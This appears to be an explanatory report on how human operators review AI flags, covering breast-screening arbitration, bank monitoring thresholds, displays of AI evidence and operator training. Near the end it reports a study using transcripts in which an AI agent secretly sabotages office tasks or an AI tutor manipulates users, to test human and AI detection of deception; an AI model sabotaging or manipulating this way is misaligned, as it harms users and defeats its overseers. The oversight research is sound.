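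The researchers took past mammograms of 50,000 women from two London centres of different kinds and analysed those of 45,602 women after exclusions. Twenty-two experienced readers, working in pairs, arbitrated 8,732 cases, of which 3,449 came from the original workflow with two human readers and 5,283 from a workflow that combined the first human reader with an AI system made by Google. The arbitrators saw the mammograms, any images from the previous screening round, the human readers' opinions and, in the AI workflow, boxes around the areas that the AI had marked as suspicious.

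The researchers counted a woman as having cancer if she received a diagnosis within 39 months. These cancers included 352 found at the original screening, 136 that caused symptoms before the next screening (interval cancers), and 235 found at the next screening, about three years later. Sensitivity is low in the table because people had missed the last two groups at the original screening. Before arbitration, a recall by either reader counts as a recall.

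| | Two human readers | Human reader and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity before arbitration | 55.7% | 65.4% |
| Sensitivity after arbitration | 48.0% | 49.2% |
| Specificity before arbitration | 91.3% | 88.2% |
| Specificity after arbitration | 96.5% | 96.8% |

Arbitration eliminated nearly all of the AI workflow's clear initial advantage in sensitivity. The arbitrators correctly overruled 2,307 of the 3,124 AI flags on women without cancer, but they also overruled 93 flags on women with cancer. Of those 93 cancers, 13 were found at the original screening, 28 between screenings and 52 at the next round.

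Warren and colleagues compare the 93 correct AI flags that arbitrators overruled with all 8,732 arbitrations, which makes them look rare. But most of those arbitrations were for women without cancer, and the total includes arbitrations from the workflow with two human readers, which did not use the AI's output. Comparing the 93 with the number of correct AI flags is more informative. The published percentages imply that the AI flagged about 332 of the cancers found at the original screening, and arbitrators overruled only 4 per cent of those flags. The AI also flagged about 105 of the interval and next-round cancers, and arbitrators overruled 80 of those flags, or 76 per cent. They overruled 74 per cent of the false alarms, so for the cancers that the AI might have caught early, arbitration was no better than chance at separating true flags from false ones.

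This is partly because of how the groups were defined. The cancers found at the original screening were ones that human readers could see, so other readers unsurprisingly agreed about them. The rest were cancers that readers had already failed to act on once.

The position of the AI's boxes explains more. Experts who took no part in the arbitration had recorded where the cancer was for 84 of the 93 women:

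- For 24 women, the AI had marked the cancer and nothing else.
- For 20, it had marked the cancer but also other areas.
- For 4 who had more than one cancer, it had marked one and missed another.
- For 36, it had not marked the cancer correctly.

An arbitrator who saw a box around healthy tissue had good grounds to reject it. Some of those 36 flags may have been correct only by coincidence. The AI flagged about 7 per cent of women who did not have cancer, and at that rate it would have flagged 26 of the 371 women with interval or next-round cancers for equally irrelevant reasons. The arbitrators' clearest mistakes were in the 24 cases where the AI had marked only the cancer. Even in those cases, the experts knew that a cancer had later appeared, and the arbitrators did not.

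These cases complicate the argument that operators should know why a case was flagged so that they can check the flag. If the displayed reason is wrong, a careful check will lead the operator to dismiss the flag, even when the flag is correct. An operator who rejects the reason should therefore ask whether anything else in the case could justify the flag. But searching the whole image again after every misplaced box would take a lot of time in a busy screening programme.

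Two other factors probably contributed. The overruled cancers had an average of 1.27 false boxes, compared with 0.52 for all women with cancer, and these may have distracted the arbitrators or made the AI seem unreliable. Also, 75 per cent of the overruled cases had images from an earlier round, compared with about half of the cases that went to arbitration in the AI workflow. The AI did not use earlier images, and arbitrators who saw no change since the last round may have concluded that it had flagged something old and harmless.

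As training, Google gave all 22 arbitrators a ten-minute video about the AI and 100 practice cases that showed the AI's decision, whether the woman had cancer, and where. The researchers added a 28-case pilot, mainly to teach the viewing software and test the procedure. Only one of the arbitrators had used AI before. The study had no untrained group, so nobody can tell whether the training helped, but it clearly did not prevent the problem. In a survey afterwards, 15 of the 21 who replied said they "somewhat trusted" the AI, the second-lowest of five options. The study used past cases, so the arbitrators' decisions had no effect on patients, and several of the researchers worked for Google.

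### Are people harder on AI than on colleagues?

The London arbitrators might have dismissed a colleague's opinion as readily as the AI's. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026) directly compared how radiologists treat the two kinds of opinion. Either a radiologist or a commercial AI system read each mammogram first and marked anything suspicious with a box. Four other radiologists then each reviewed the mammograms of all 220 women and could accept, delete or add boxes. This gave 1,760 decisions, one per breast from each reviewer. The researchers randomly varied whether the first reader was a radiologist or the AI, and whether they told the reviewer which it was.

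The AI found about as many cancers as the human first readers but raised more false alarms, with a specificity of 71.5 per cent compared with 84.5 per cent. As a result, 80.8 per cent of final decisions were correct when the AI read first, compared with 85.0 per cent when a radiologist did. However, the reviewers were better at dealing with the AI's mistakes than with a radiologist's. Once the researchers took into account whether the first reading was right, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high when the AI read first. Reviewers corrected the AI in 19.1 per cent of readings when they knew it was an AI, and in 13.6 per cent when they did not.

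The effect of revealing the source suggests that the reviewers examined the AI's work more critically. But they may also have corrected its mistakes more often because those mistakes were easier to recognise. They removed 63 per cent of its false marks on large, harmless calcium deposits, but only 21 per cent of those on harmless masses.

The reviewers deleted 13 correct cancer marks, all of them from the AI. Distrust of the AI doesn't easily explain six of these deletions, because the reviewers had not been told who the first reader was and the boxes looked the same either way. Most of the 13 marks were on small masses or subtle asymmetries, so the AI may have been right about things that people find hard to see, as in London.

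The experiment was run at a single centre in France, and one of the researchers worked for the company that makes the AI. About 39 per cent of the women had cancer, compared with fewer than 1 per cent in ordinary screening, which may have made the reviewers more alert. The reviewers had no earlier images to compare. Each had completed a half-hour session with 10 sample cases and read a one-page summary of the AI's accuracy and common mistakes.

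That summary may be one reason these radiologists resisted the AI more than those in the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, who first saw ten correct suggestions in a row. The tasks also differed. Deleting a box around something harmless is probably easier than replacing a suggested category with a better one. Nobody has tested these explanations against each other.

The French reviewers were somewhat better at rejecting a false mark than at finding an unmarked cancer. They removed 193 of the 394 false alarms raised by the two kinds of first reader, but found only 20 of the 52 cancers that the first reader had missed. Without a specific mark to check, people have to search the whole image.

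### After many false alarms

People who experience many false alarms may stop responding properly to true ones, a problem known as alarm fatigue. It is easy to confuse with sound reasoning, because an operator who learns that most flags are false should start each case with a lower estimate that the flag is true, and will rightly dismiss more flags. The problem begins when the operator also stops looking for the evidence that would distinguish true flags from false ones.

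An organisation may not notice this if it measures only how often operators are right. In the earlier example, 90 of the 585 flagged payments were fraudulent. An analyst who dismissed all 585 without opening them would be right 85 per cent of the time and let through every fraud the classifier had caught.

The screening studies show why alarm fatigue is plausible but do not establish that it occurred. In London, only about one in eight women the AI flagged had cancer, and the arbitrators dismissed most flags, but the researchers did not report whether the arbitrators became less careful as false alarms accumulated. In the Nottingham pilot, readers spent a median of 34 seconds on images with four or more marks, compared with 25 seconds on images with none, so extra marks at first created more work rather than less attention. RSNA reports that the radiologists studied by Dratsch and colleagues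 sped up during the experiment, but they may just have been getting used to the software.

The hospital radiologists described earlier, who used software to detect blocked lung arteries, rejected fewer of its positive findings over time. Alarm fatigue would probably have led them to reject more. To detect alarm fatigue, researchers would have to follow the same operators for months and check whether they missed more true cases after long runs of false alarms.

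### More flags than people can review

Even attentive operators will fail if they have too many cases. Suppose a classifier flags 100 payments a day and the analysts can review 80, starting with the oldest. The backlog grows by 20 payments a day, or a quarter of a day's work. After eight working days, a new flag waits two days before anyone opens it. A British bank has only until the end of the next business day to establish grounds for suspicion, so the analysts now open every new flag too late.

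Managers can hire more analysts or ask them to spend less time on each payment. They can also raise the threshold until the classifier flags only 80 payments a day. Raising the threshold removes the backlog, but some of the frauds that analysts would have reviewed late will never enter the queue, so nobody will review them.

American regulators found that Bank of America had left cases unread and set thresholds badly. On 13 October 2026, the U.S. Treasury announced penalties of more than $1.21 billion against the bank, of which $1.2 billion came from the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the part of the Treasury that enforces the rules against money laundering. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises large banks, imposed $750 million, but FinCEN credited this against its own penalty, according to IBTimes UK's *Bank of America Faces Massive Penalties*.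 The bank admitted the facts and the violations in FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2026).

American banks must monitor transactions and report suspicious ones to the authorities. At Bank of America, an automated system opened cases for investigators to review. The OCC, a federal bank regulator, found that the bank had not reported between 18 and 44 per cent of potentially suspicious activity, according to *AML Regulatory Roundup* (2026), a summary by the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. In some instances the bank had too few investigators to handle the open cases, and in others the system had never opened a case for activity that needed one.

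The shortage of staff seems to have influenced what the system looked for. The Legal 500's *Record Penalty Against Bank Of America* (2026) summarises FinCEN's findings. The bank's own tests repeatedly showed that the system weighted some risks wrongly and that some activity below the threshold was reportable. Yet when the bank adjusted the weights in 2021, it lowered them overall, and described the change in terms of "case load reduction" and a "permissible" loss of reports. When it finally lowered the thresholds, it expected to conduct twice as many investigations and to need about 750 more staff.

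Workload is a reasonable consideration when choosing a threshold, because exhausted or hurried reviewers make more mistakes. But the choice must also account for the consequences of the cases the system will miss. For most of the period in question, Bank of America had no objective limit on how many misses it would tolerate. FinCEN found that the bank had probably saved hundreds of millions of dollars in compliance costs.

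The system's thresholds and risk weights may have been part of rules written by people, so this may not be a case about AI. The same thing can happen with a trained classifier, because an organisation still chooses the threshold and hires the reviewers.

The OCC also criticised the bank for not properly training key staff to identify, investigate and report suspicious activity, according to *OCC Hits Bank of America With Record $750 Million Penalty* (2026), a news report based on the regulator's announcement. Better training might have improved the investigations that took place, but investigators could not review the potentially suspicious activity that never reached them, a problem the bank had known about for years. In December 2024, the OCC (2024) ordered the bank to correct its deficiencies, but the problem persisted more than a year later.

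Delay also made some of the completed work less useful. The bank was late in reporting more than $5 billion in suspicious transactions, and IBTimes UK notes that the late reports were of limited use to law enforcement. (A suspicious transaction is not necessarily a criminal one.)

### When the decision has no effect

Bank of America also had trouble acting on the concerns its staff did raise. According to The Legal 500, compliance staff recommended ending a customer relationship, but the bank softened the recommendation to protect revenue. Risks continued even after staff had reported them to the anti-money-laundering compliance officer and the head of the business line.

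FinCEN would have let the bank monitor risky customers more closely or restrict what they could do, rather than close their accounts, as long as the response was proportionate to the risk. This flexibility is sensible, but someone has to set a rule for which response each level of risk requires. Without one, an operator can investigate a case correctly and pass it to the right person, and the bank may still do nothing about it.

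At Kenwood High School in Maryland, reviewers cancelled a false gun alert, but the principal still passed it on and the police acted on it, so more careful reviewing could not have prevented the mistake.

A cancellation protects people only if it reaches everyone who received the alert and they understand that it is final. Anyone who misses or misunderstands it could restart the response. Information can also get lost as people pass an alert on. A principal who receives the alert from the software may know that it is an unconfirmed match in a camera image, but a police officer who hears about it third-hand may know only that a student might have a gun. Anyone who passes on an alert should therefore say whether a person has reviewed it and what that person decided.

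## What should operators be shown along with a flag?

Some information shown with a flag helps operators check whether the flag is right, but most of what researchers have tested recently mainly makes operators more willing to agree with it. The best results came from showing people the evidence the AI had found without its conclusion.

### What each addition lets the operator check

Suppose again that a fraud classifier flags a large transfer to an account the customer has never paid before. The bank could show the analyst any of the following.

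| Shown with the flag | Example | What the analyst can check with it |
|---|---|---|
| The bare referral | "For review" | Nothing about this payment. She can only start from the share of such referrals that turn out to be fraud. |
| The predicted category | "Investment scam" | Whether the facts fit that kind of fraud |
| A confidence figure | "85% likely to be fraud" | Whether about 85 of every 100 payments with this figure were fraudulent, if the bank keeps count |
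| Highlighted features | The amount and the payee appear in red | Whether those entries are correct and have an innocent explanation |
| Written reasoning | "The customer has never paid anyone this much, and the account is four days old" | Whether each statement is true and the conclusion follows |
| Source evidence | Another customer's complaint about the same account | Whether the complaint is credible and really concerns this account |
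| Competing answers | The case for "scam" beside the case for "house deposit" | Which further fact would settle the matter, such as the name of a solicitor |

The information shown with a flag can be about the software, such as a note that it treats new accounts as suspicious, or about the payment, such as a complaint from someone who lost money to the same account. Even if the software already used the complaint in its score, the analyst can check whether it interpreted the complaint correctly.

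Operators also need to know what a confidence figure means. In most of the experiments below, confidence means the estimated chance that the AI's answer is right, whichever answer it gave. A fraud score of 0.1 is therefore a confidence of 0.9 in the answer "honest". An operator who mixes up the two scales could mistake that 0.9 for a high fraud score.

### What researchers had found by 2023

Explanations were meant to help people notice when an AI's reasons were bad. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) cites an early experiment by Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) in which explanations made people accept the AI's advice more often, whether it was right or wrong. Jabbour and colleagues (2023) gave hospital clinicians a deliberately biased diagnostic model, and explanations did not reliably protect them from its mistakes.

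Explanations can work better when they make the AI's answer easier to check. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) found that people relied less on wrong answers when the explanation made an answer much easier to check than to work out themselves. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) instead changed the procedure, for example by making people decide before they saw the AI's advice. This reduced over-reliance but took more effort.

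Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2022) studied deferrals using data from wildlife conservation. People did best when they knew that the AI had deferred a case but did not see its prediction. This may be because people who see a weak prediction give it too much weight.

### Richer advice about used cars

Mishra and colleagues tested whether people judge an AI's advice better when they can see how it came about. They asked 240 people in Germany and Austria whether the asking prices in used-car listings were reasonable or too high. The participants had bought or evaluated used cars before, but not professionally. Three car experts had decided the correct answers beforehand.

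The advice came from GPT-5.1, a general-purpose model made by OpenAI. The researchers queried it three times about each car, once with the photographs, once with the specifications (such as mileage and year of registration) and once with both. Every participant saw the combined verdict, which came from the third query. Some also saw the separate verdicts on the photographs and the specifications, some saw a written explanation, and some saw both, with an explanation for each verdict. Each participant judged 16 cars, and the combined verdict was right for 12 of them.

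| Display | Accepted right advice | Rejected wrong advice | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined verdict only | 67.8% | 43.8% | 61.8% |
| With separate verdicts | 72.1% | 36.3% | 63.1% |
| With an explanation | 71.8% | 40.0% | 63.9% |
| With both | 77.4% | 35.4% | 66.9% |

People with the fullest display made the most correct decisions, but only because they agreed with the AI more often, both when it was right and when it was wrong. Someone who accepted every verdict without looking at the cars would have been right 75 per cent of the time, more often than any of the four groups.

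The drop in the second column could be due to chance when all four displays are compared (p = 0.22). But when the groups are combined, showing the separate verdicts lowered the rejection of wrong advice from 41.9 to 35.8 per cent, which was just statistically significant (p = 0.04). Written explanations raised the acceptance of right advice about as much as the separate verdicts did, but had no clear effect on the rejection of wrong advice.

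The separate verdicts changed people's decisions only when the two agreed. On those cars, people who could see the agreement rejected 25 per cent of the wrong advice, compared with 37.5 per cent among those who could not. Yet the researchers had chosen the cars so that the advice was right equally often whether or not the verdicts agreed. Participants seem to have treated the matching verdicts as two separate opinions, although both came from the same model. This resembles the double counting that misled the radiologists who combined an AI's reading of an X-ray with their own.

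Visible disagreement between two parts of the software made no difference. Participants did not know what it meant, and they could not have learned this for themselves because they never found out whether their decisions were right. In this experiment, the disagreement was also unrelated to whether the software was wrong. In many real systems it may well be a sign of error, and operators could learn to use it if someone measured how often the software is wrong in such cases and told them.

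Making people agree with the AI more often raises accuracy only when the AI is usually right, and in many systems most flags are wrong. Suppose the rates in the table carried over to the earlier fraud queue, where 15 per cent of flags are right. People who saw only the combined verdict would decide about 47 per cent of cases correctly, and people with the fullest display about 42 per cent. The two displays would produce equal accuracy if the AI were right about 47 per cent of the time. Fraud analysts would soon learn to reject more flags than these participants did, so the exact figures would not hold. But a bank could easily make its analysts' decisions worse by copying a display that worked well with a more accurate system.

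### Highlighted words and written reasons

Highlighting seems to persuade people less than prose does. *AI Knows Best?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared the two by asking 95 people, about half of them trained tutors, whether a tutor's praise of a student was effective. Each person judged 20 responses without AI and 20 with each of four displays. The AI, a version of GPT-4, gave the wrong verdict on 4 of every 20.

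The table shows how often people made the wrong decision when the AI was wrong. The first row covers cases people judged without seeing the AI's verdict.

| Display | Trained tutors | Other participants |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 52% | 54% |
| Verdict only | 66% | 76% |
| Verdict and highlighted words | 65% | 79% |
| Verdict and written reasoning | 75% | 80% |
| Verdict, highlighting and reasoning | 72% | 84% |

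When the AI's verdict was wrong, people got about half of the cases wrong even without seeing it, so these cases were hard and the AI did not cause every mistake. Seeing the wrong verdict led to more errors, and adding written reasoning increased them further, while highlighting had no statistically significant effect. Written reasoning also led people to dismiss fewer correct verdicts, so it had little effect on overall accuracy. People took about 6 or 7 seconds per case with the verdict alone and between 10 and 13 seconds with either kind of explanation.

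The percentages are rough because there were only four wrong verdicts per person under each display. But if an organisation adds written reasons to its flags, operators may spend the extra reading time being persuaded by the reasons instead of checking them.

### Deciding before the AI's answer appears

The German screening software showed its alerts only after radiologists had judged the mammogram themselves. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) observed a similar procedure among 23 experienced trivia players in nine teams. On some questions, a team agreed on its own answer, then saw the answers of two AI systems, each with a confidence figure and an explanation, before choosing a final answer.

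The teams' first answers were right 42.8 per cent of the time, and their final answers were right 81.7 per cent of the time. Choosing one of the two AI systems at random would have given 59.4 per cent. When their first answer was right, teams switched to a wrong answer from the AI in only 1.7 per cent of cases.

Committing to an answer early can also make people stick with a mistake. Overall, teams missed only 3.9 per cent of their chances to replace a wrong answer with a correct one from the AI. When one of the two systems agreed with their wrong answer, they missed 64.5 per cent of those chances. As with the used cars, people took agreement as confirmation. Gor and colleagues did not test teams that saw the AI's answers from the start, so we can't tell how much of either result came from deciding first.

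When a team in the tournament disagreed with an AI system, the system's confidence figure was almost no help in telling which of them was right. Different people had built the 16 systems, and 90 per cent from one did not mean the same as 90 per cent from another. An organisation that sends flags from several vendors to the same operator will also have this problem unless it checks each vendor's figures against outcomes and puts them on a common scale.

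The players tended to pick explanations that contained quotations or resembled the wording of the question, but coherent reasoning and an understanding of the question were better signs that the answer was right. Among the strongest indicators, only the use of specific evidence from the question predicted both the players' choices and the correct answers. These are correlations from a game with deliberately tricky questions, but they suggest that the effect of evidence should be tested separately.

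### Showing the evidence without the verdict

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) ran such a test in *Human-AI Complementarity*, studying people who check whether AI-written sentences are true. AI companies depend on this form of oversight because they use human ratings to train and evaluate their models. The 1,918 sentences came from answers Google's Gemini had given to real users, and trained fact-checkers had established which were accurate.

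The researchers also built an AI checker. It splits a sentence into separate claims, searches the web, selects quotations, reasons about each claim and gives a verdict. They ran it 50 times on each sentence, discarded badly formatted outputs and took the most common verdict. The checker's confidence was the share of the remaining runs that gave that verdict.

The AI checker was right about 87.7 per cent of the sentences. Paid online participants were right 75.1 per cent of the time individually, and 80.6 per cent when the researchers took the majority verdict on each sentence. Yet people could still improve the result if they received the right sentences. Sending a group of cases to people changes overall accuracy by

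*s* × (*h* − *a*),

where *s* is the share of all cases in the group, *h* is the people's accuracy on it and *a* is the AI's. It doesn't matter who is better on the cases outside the group.

The researchers sent people the 280 sentences on which the AI's confidence was 0.62 or less. On these, the AI was right 60.5 per cent of the time and the majority of people 71.3 per cent. The group made up 14.6 per cent of the sentences, so the gain was 0.146 × 10.8, or about 1.6 percentage points, which raised overall accuracy to 89.3 per cent. (They chose the threshold using the same sentences on which they report the result, so it may be slightly flattering.)

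They then tested which kind of help made people more accurate on those 280 sentences. One group of participants had no help, and nine other groups each saw a different selection from the AI checker's output. Each group had about 72 people. The table shows four of the ten groups.

| Shown to participants | Accuracy when the AI's verdict was right | Accuracy when it was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
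| Nothing | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and selected quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| The same, with reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |
| Full output arguing for each of two opposite verdicts | no clear change | no clear change | 64.9% |

The 45 per cent is an estimate derived from the other figures in its row, not a published figure. People who saw the reasoning and the verdicts did best when the AI was right and worst when it was wrong. Those who saw only search results and quotations improved less when the AI was right, but their accuracy did not fall when it was wrong. Only their display raised overall accuracy by a statistically significant amount.

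Warnings did not prevent the over-reliance. Participants saw warnings in several places on the screen that the AI's output could be misleading, and were asked in an introduction to be critical of it. In a separate test, Jain and colleagues offered people double pay if at least 80 per cent of their ratings were correct. Participants who saw the verdicts and reasoning still did worse when the AI was wrong.

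The advantage of evidence alone is promising but uncertain. Its p-value was 0.023, and with nine displays to compare, a strict correction for multiple tests would require about 0.006. Most of the other displays were not significantly worse. A follow-up experiment with 264 people gave better results. The majority verdict of people who saw the evidence was right on 84.5 per cent of the difficult sentences, and overall accuracy rose to 91.3 per cent. But many of the participants had taken part before, and practice probably explains some of the improvement.

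In a third round, participants from the same pool, who by then had more practice, were right 82.7 per cent of the time across all sentences without help, up from 75.1 per cent in the first round. Showing them the evidence no longer improved their accuracy on difficult sentences. Showing them the full output, with its verdict and confidence, made them do worse than they did without help. A display that suits new operators may therefore hinder experienced ones, and an organisation that tests its review screen only once, with beginners, would miss this.

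Participants who saw the two opposing arguments were not misled by wrong verdicts, but they also gained nothing from right ones. This display had twice as much text as the next longest, and people may have stopped reading. Jain and colleagues had also not trained their AI to argue for both sides, so a better version might help more.

### When the AI is usually better than the operator

Fact-checking with a search engine may be unusually easy for people to oversee, because anyone can read a quotation and compare it with a claim. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested similar methods on a wider range of tasks. Its 1,886 questions covered scientific knowledge, facts, long texts and the detection of deceptive behaviour by AI systems. The AI was GPT-5-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, and about 420 paid online participants answered without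 help.

They left out one set of questions that were too easy for the AI, and used some of the rest to tune their methods. On the 952 test questions, the AI was right 68.9 per cent of the time and the majority of people 49.9 per cent. People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9 per cent of questions, so even a perfect method of choosing between the two would have reached only about 78 per cent. The best method they tried reached 69.3 per cent, a gain of 0.4 percentage points over the AI alone that could easily be due to chance.

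Xu and colleagues also picked out 191 questions on which the AI had low confidence, and used 122 of them for the test. Individual participants were right 28.4 per cent of the time and the AI 37.7 per cent, whereas people did better than the AI on the difficult sentences in the fact-checking study. By the formula above, sending such questions to unaided individuals lowers accuracy.

A new set of 46 participants then saw the AI's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. Individual accuracy rose to 38.3 per cent. People improved by 17.4 percentage points where the AI's main answer was right, but the 5.3-point improvement where it was wrong was not statistically significant. Majority-vote accuracy rose much less, from 35.2 to 38.5 per cent.

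Xu and colleagues interpret the uneven gain as over-reliance. That may be too harsh, because on average people did not get worse when the AI was wrong, whereas people in the fact-checking study did when they saw its verdict and reasoning. The gain may simply be uneven because people learn a right answer by seeing it, and nothing on the screen helped them when the right answer wasn't there. But there were signs of misplaced trust. People tended to settle on the first suggestion and discount the second, even when the second was correct, and on tedious tasks they used a suggestion as a shortcut instead of checking it.

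In either case, people who saw the AI's answers were right about as often as the AI alone, so they added very little. An organisation that looked only at the rise from 28.4 to 38.3 per cent might believe that it had made its overseers much better at their job. Organisations should separately report overseers' accuracy on the cases where the AI is wrong, because that is the accuracy that matters for oversight.

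A second method split each question into smaller ones, about nine on average, and asked people to answer only those on which the AI was unsure. The AI then combined all the answers into one. Accuracy rose on some questions that involved searching for facts or reading a long text, but the combined answers to all 17 questions about deception were wrong. Participants were supposed to judge whether an AI assistant in a conversation was behaving suspiciously, but nobody was asked this. The software had divided up the subject of the conversation instead, and asked them about gardening, for example. If an AI system prepares the questions for the people who oversee it, someone has to check that those questions still cover what the oversight is for.

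### When confidence does not separate right from wrong

Deferral works only if wrong answers tend to have lower confidence than right ones. Researchers measure this tendency with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 1 means that confidence separates right answers from wrong ones perfectly, and 0.5 means that it does no better than chance.

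On the 191 mixed questions, the best measure of GPT-5-mini's confidence had an AUROC of about 0.8. Part of that score may reflect differences between the sets of questions, since the AI found some sets much harder than others. On 306 transcripts testing deception detection, all 39 measures that Xu and colleagues tried had AUROCs close to 0.5. Some of these transcripts showed an AI agent doing office tasks, such as organising emails, and sometimes also secretly committing sabotage. On those, GPT-5-mini was wrong about 40 per cent of the time and still highly confident.

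Suppose an AI judges 1,000 such transcripts, and its confidence figures don't help predict which judgements are wrong. At its error rate across the 306, it gets 232 wrong. If people have time to review only the 100 transcripts with the lowest confidence, they will see about 23 of the errors, as they would in a random 100, and the other 209 will go unreviewed. The AI is right on about 77 per cent of the reviewed transcripts, the same as on the rest, so the reviewers improve the result only if they are right more often than that.

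Overseers who are generally less accurate than the AI can contribute only on the cases they judge better than it does, and a useful confidence figure is one way to find those cases. Without it, they receive an ordinary mix of cases, on which the AI is more accurate. In the test portion of the deception tasks, the majority of participants were right about 66 per cent of the time and the AI about 73 per cent.

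Recalibration cannot solve this. If the AI shows 95 per cent confidence but is right 77 per cent of the time, its developers can correct the displayed figure to 77. The figure is then accurate, but if right and wrong answers all carry the same figure, operators still can't use it to decide which to review.

Sorting cases by kind may work better than sorting them by confidence. Xu and colleagues found that humans and the AI tended to miss different things. In the transcripts of office work, people noticed warning signs familiar from everyday fraud, while the AI was better at finding sabotage hidden in routine operations. In another set, where an AI tutor tried to get its user to do something unsafe, such as clicking on a suspicious link, people recognised the manipulation and the AI recognised the technical threats. Nobody has yet tested a rule that refers cases by kind. An organisation could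 try one by having people and the AI independently judge the same random sample, then comparing how often each was right on each kind of case.

The participants in these two studies were not specialists, and both AI models are weaker than the best ones now available. Experts might find many more of the AI's mistakes, and a newer model might make fewer mistakes or be better at indicating when it is unsure. An organisation therefore needs results from its own operators and its own system, and must collect them again whenever either changes. Until it knows whether the AI is right more often when it is confident, it should keep some of its reviewers' time for cases on which the AI is confident.

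## What should operators be taught, and how are the practice cases chosen?

To use what their screen shows, operators need to know what a score or flag means and where the classifier tends to go wrong. A general course can teach what scores and flags mean, because that is much the same for every classifier. The typical mistakes differ from one system to the next, so operators have to learn them from cases their own system has already handled.

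### Testing what the ICO wants operators to know

The ICO's guidance says operators should learn how machine learning produces its outputs, what the system does well and badly, how people come to rely on it too much or too little, how to use its outputs as evidence, and how to apply them to an individual. It does not explain how to check whether operators have learned this, so the table gives a possible test for each subject. Several tests use the fraud classifier described earlier, whose flags are right about 15 per cent of the time when 1 per cent of payments are fraudulent.

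| Subject | Test | Good result |
|---|---|---|
| How machine learning produces its outputs | The bank starts using the classifier in a branch where fraud is a fifth as common. What share of the flags there will be right? | About 3.5 per cent |
| Strengths and limits | Look at 20 past flags, half of them right, and guess which are which | Clearly more than 10 correct guesses |
| Over-reliance and distrust | Decide 20 past cases, with the AI right about half of them | Few mistakes in either half |
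| Outputs as evidence | Estimate the chance of fraud after rereading the payment history, then after a suspicious phone call | Little change after the rereading, unless the data were wrong, and a large rise after the call |
| Application to the individual | Decide two benefit claims flagged for the same fall in income, one with a redundancy letter on file | Different decisions, each with a reason the claimant could dispute |

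All five tests require a judgement about cases, because people can know the theory and not apply it. For example, the radiologists who double-counted the AI's evidence had already passed a comprehension test.

The test for over-reliance and distrust needs separate scores for the correct flags and the wrong ones. When half the flags are correct, an operator could score 10 out of 20 by accepting everything, rejecting everything or guessing. Trainers who balance the cases this way also need to tell operators that far fewer flags are correct in the real queue. Otherwise, operators may start work expecting half of them to be right.

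The ICO wants operators to understand signs of uncertainty such as confidence intervals. If the bank calculated its 15 per cent from only 100 flags, the true share could easily be between 9 and 23 per cent. Operators should also know that measures of performance can conflict. For example, a claim that the software is "more accurate" after a change of threshold means little unless operators know which measure improved.

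The guidance also tells trainers not to portray AI systems as human. An analyst who hears that the classifier "suspects" a customer may assume it has reasons she can't see, when it has only computed a score.

The syllabus lists three mistakes people make with statistical evidence. They trust a prediction too much because the data were consistent in the past, they see meaning in any cluster of data points, and they overlook social patterns that the statistics leave out. A trainer could turn each mistake into a practice case: a fraud model that worked for three years until criminals changed their methods, a group of flags in one street that arose by chance, and a town where incomes fell because a factory closed.

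The ICO notes that people may over-rely on AI because they fear that disagreeing with a result will make them liable. Training cannot remove that fear if it is justified, so the ICO also wants organisations to set clear rules of accountability.

### Referral types, local rules and contacts

The ICO's syllabus treats every output as a prediction about a person and does not distinguish flags from other referrals. To test whether operators know the difference, a trainer can show them the same payment four times, as a flag, a deferral, a sign-off case and a random audit, and ask each time how likely fraud is before any further checks. In the running example, the correct answers range from 1 per cent for a random audit of all payments to 50 per cent for a deferral with a calibrated score of 0.5. The bank has to supply the figure for a sign-off case.

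The syllabus also has little on what to do after reaching a judgement. Operators need to know how long they have, what evidence the decision requires, which actions they may take without approval, and what the system does if nobody responds. These rules differ between organisations, so each has to write its own. A timed exercise tests whether operators know them better than a questionnaire does. For example, the trainer gives an analyst a flagged payment that arrived yesterday morning and watches whether she checks the deadline before she starts reviewing the file.

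Operators must also know whom to contact and how to confirm that the message got through. A useful exercise would start where the reviewers at Kenwood High School stopped, with a false gun alert already cancelled. Trainees would then work out who else received the alert and how to confirm that those people have seen the cancellation.

Hospitals have built such rules into systems that look for early signs of sepsis, which is life-threatening organ failure caused by the body's response to infection. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* (Nguyen, Krishtopaytis and colleagues, 2026) describes one called Sepsis Watch, in which a rapid response nurse reviews the flag and follows a set route for escalating it. Studies have linked this arrangement to faster antibiotic treatment. The review also covers a project in five emergency departments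 that combined automated monitoring with nurse navigators and remote consultations. The share of patients who received every step of a timed treatment checklist rose from 68.4 to 78.3 per cent. Because the project made these changes all at once and compared the result with an earlier period, it can't show how much the clear division of roles contributed.

### Choosing the cases that change decisions

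General knowledge tells an operator that classifiers have weak spots, but not where those of her own system are. She could find out by making mistakes on the job, if anyone tells her the outcomes. Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2022), in *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, proposed a way to teach her beforehand with a small number of carefully chosen cases. ("Defer" in their title means that the person lets the AI decide, the opposite direction from the deferrals discussed so far.)

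Suppose a classifier flags possible intruders in images from a site's security cameras. A new guard always trusts it and sends a patrol for every flag. The site has records of 1,000 past flags, which show what was there and how often guards were wrong when they judged the live video themselves.

| Past flags | Number | Errors if she follows the classifier | Errors if she judges for herself |
|---|---|---|---|
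| Daytime | 600 | 60 | 120 |
| Night, floodlit areas | 100 | 15 | 20 |
| Night, unlit areas | 300 | 200 | 80 |
| All | 1,000 | 275 | 220 |

The guard currently makes 275 errors per 1,000 flags. If she followed the classifier except in unlit areas at night, she would make 155. The aim is to teach her this rule with as few practice cases as possible.

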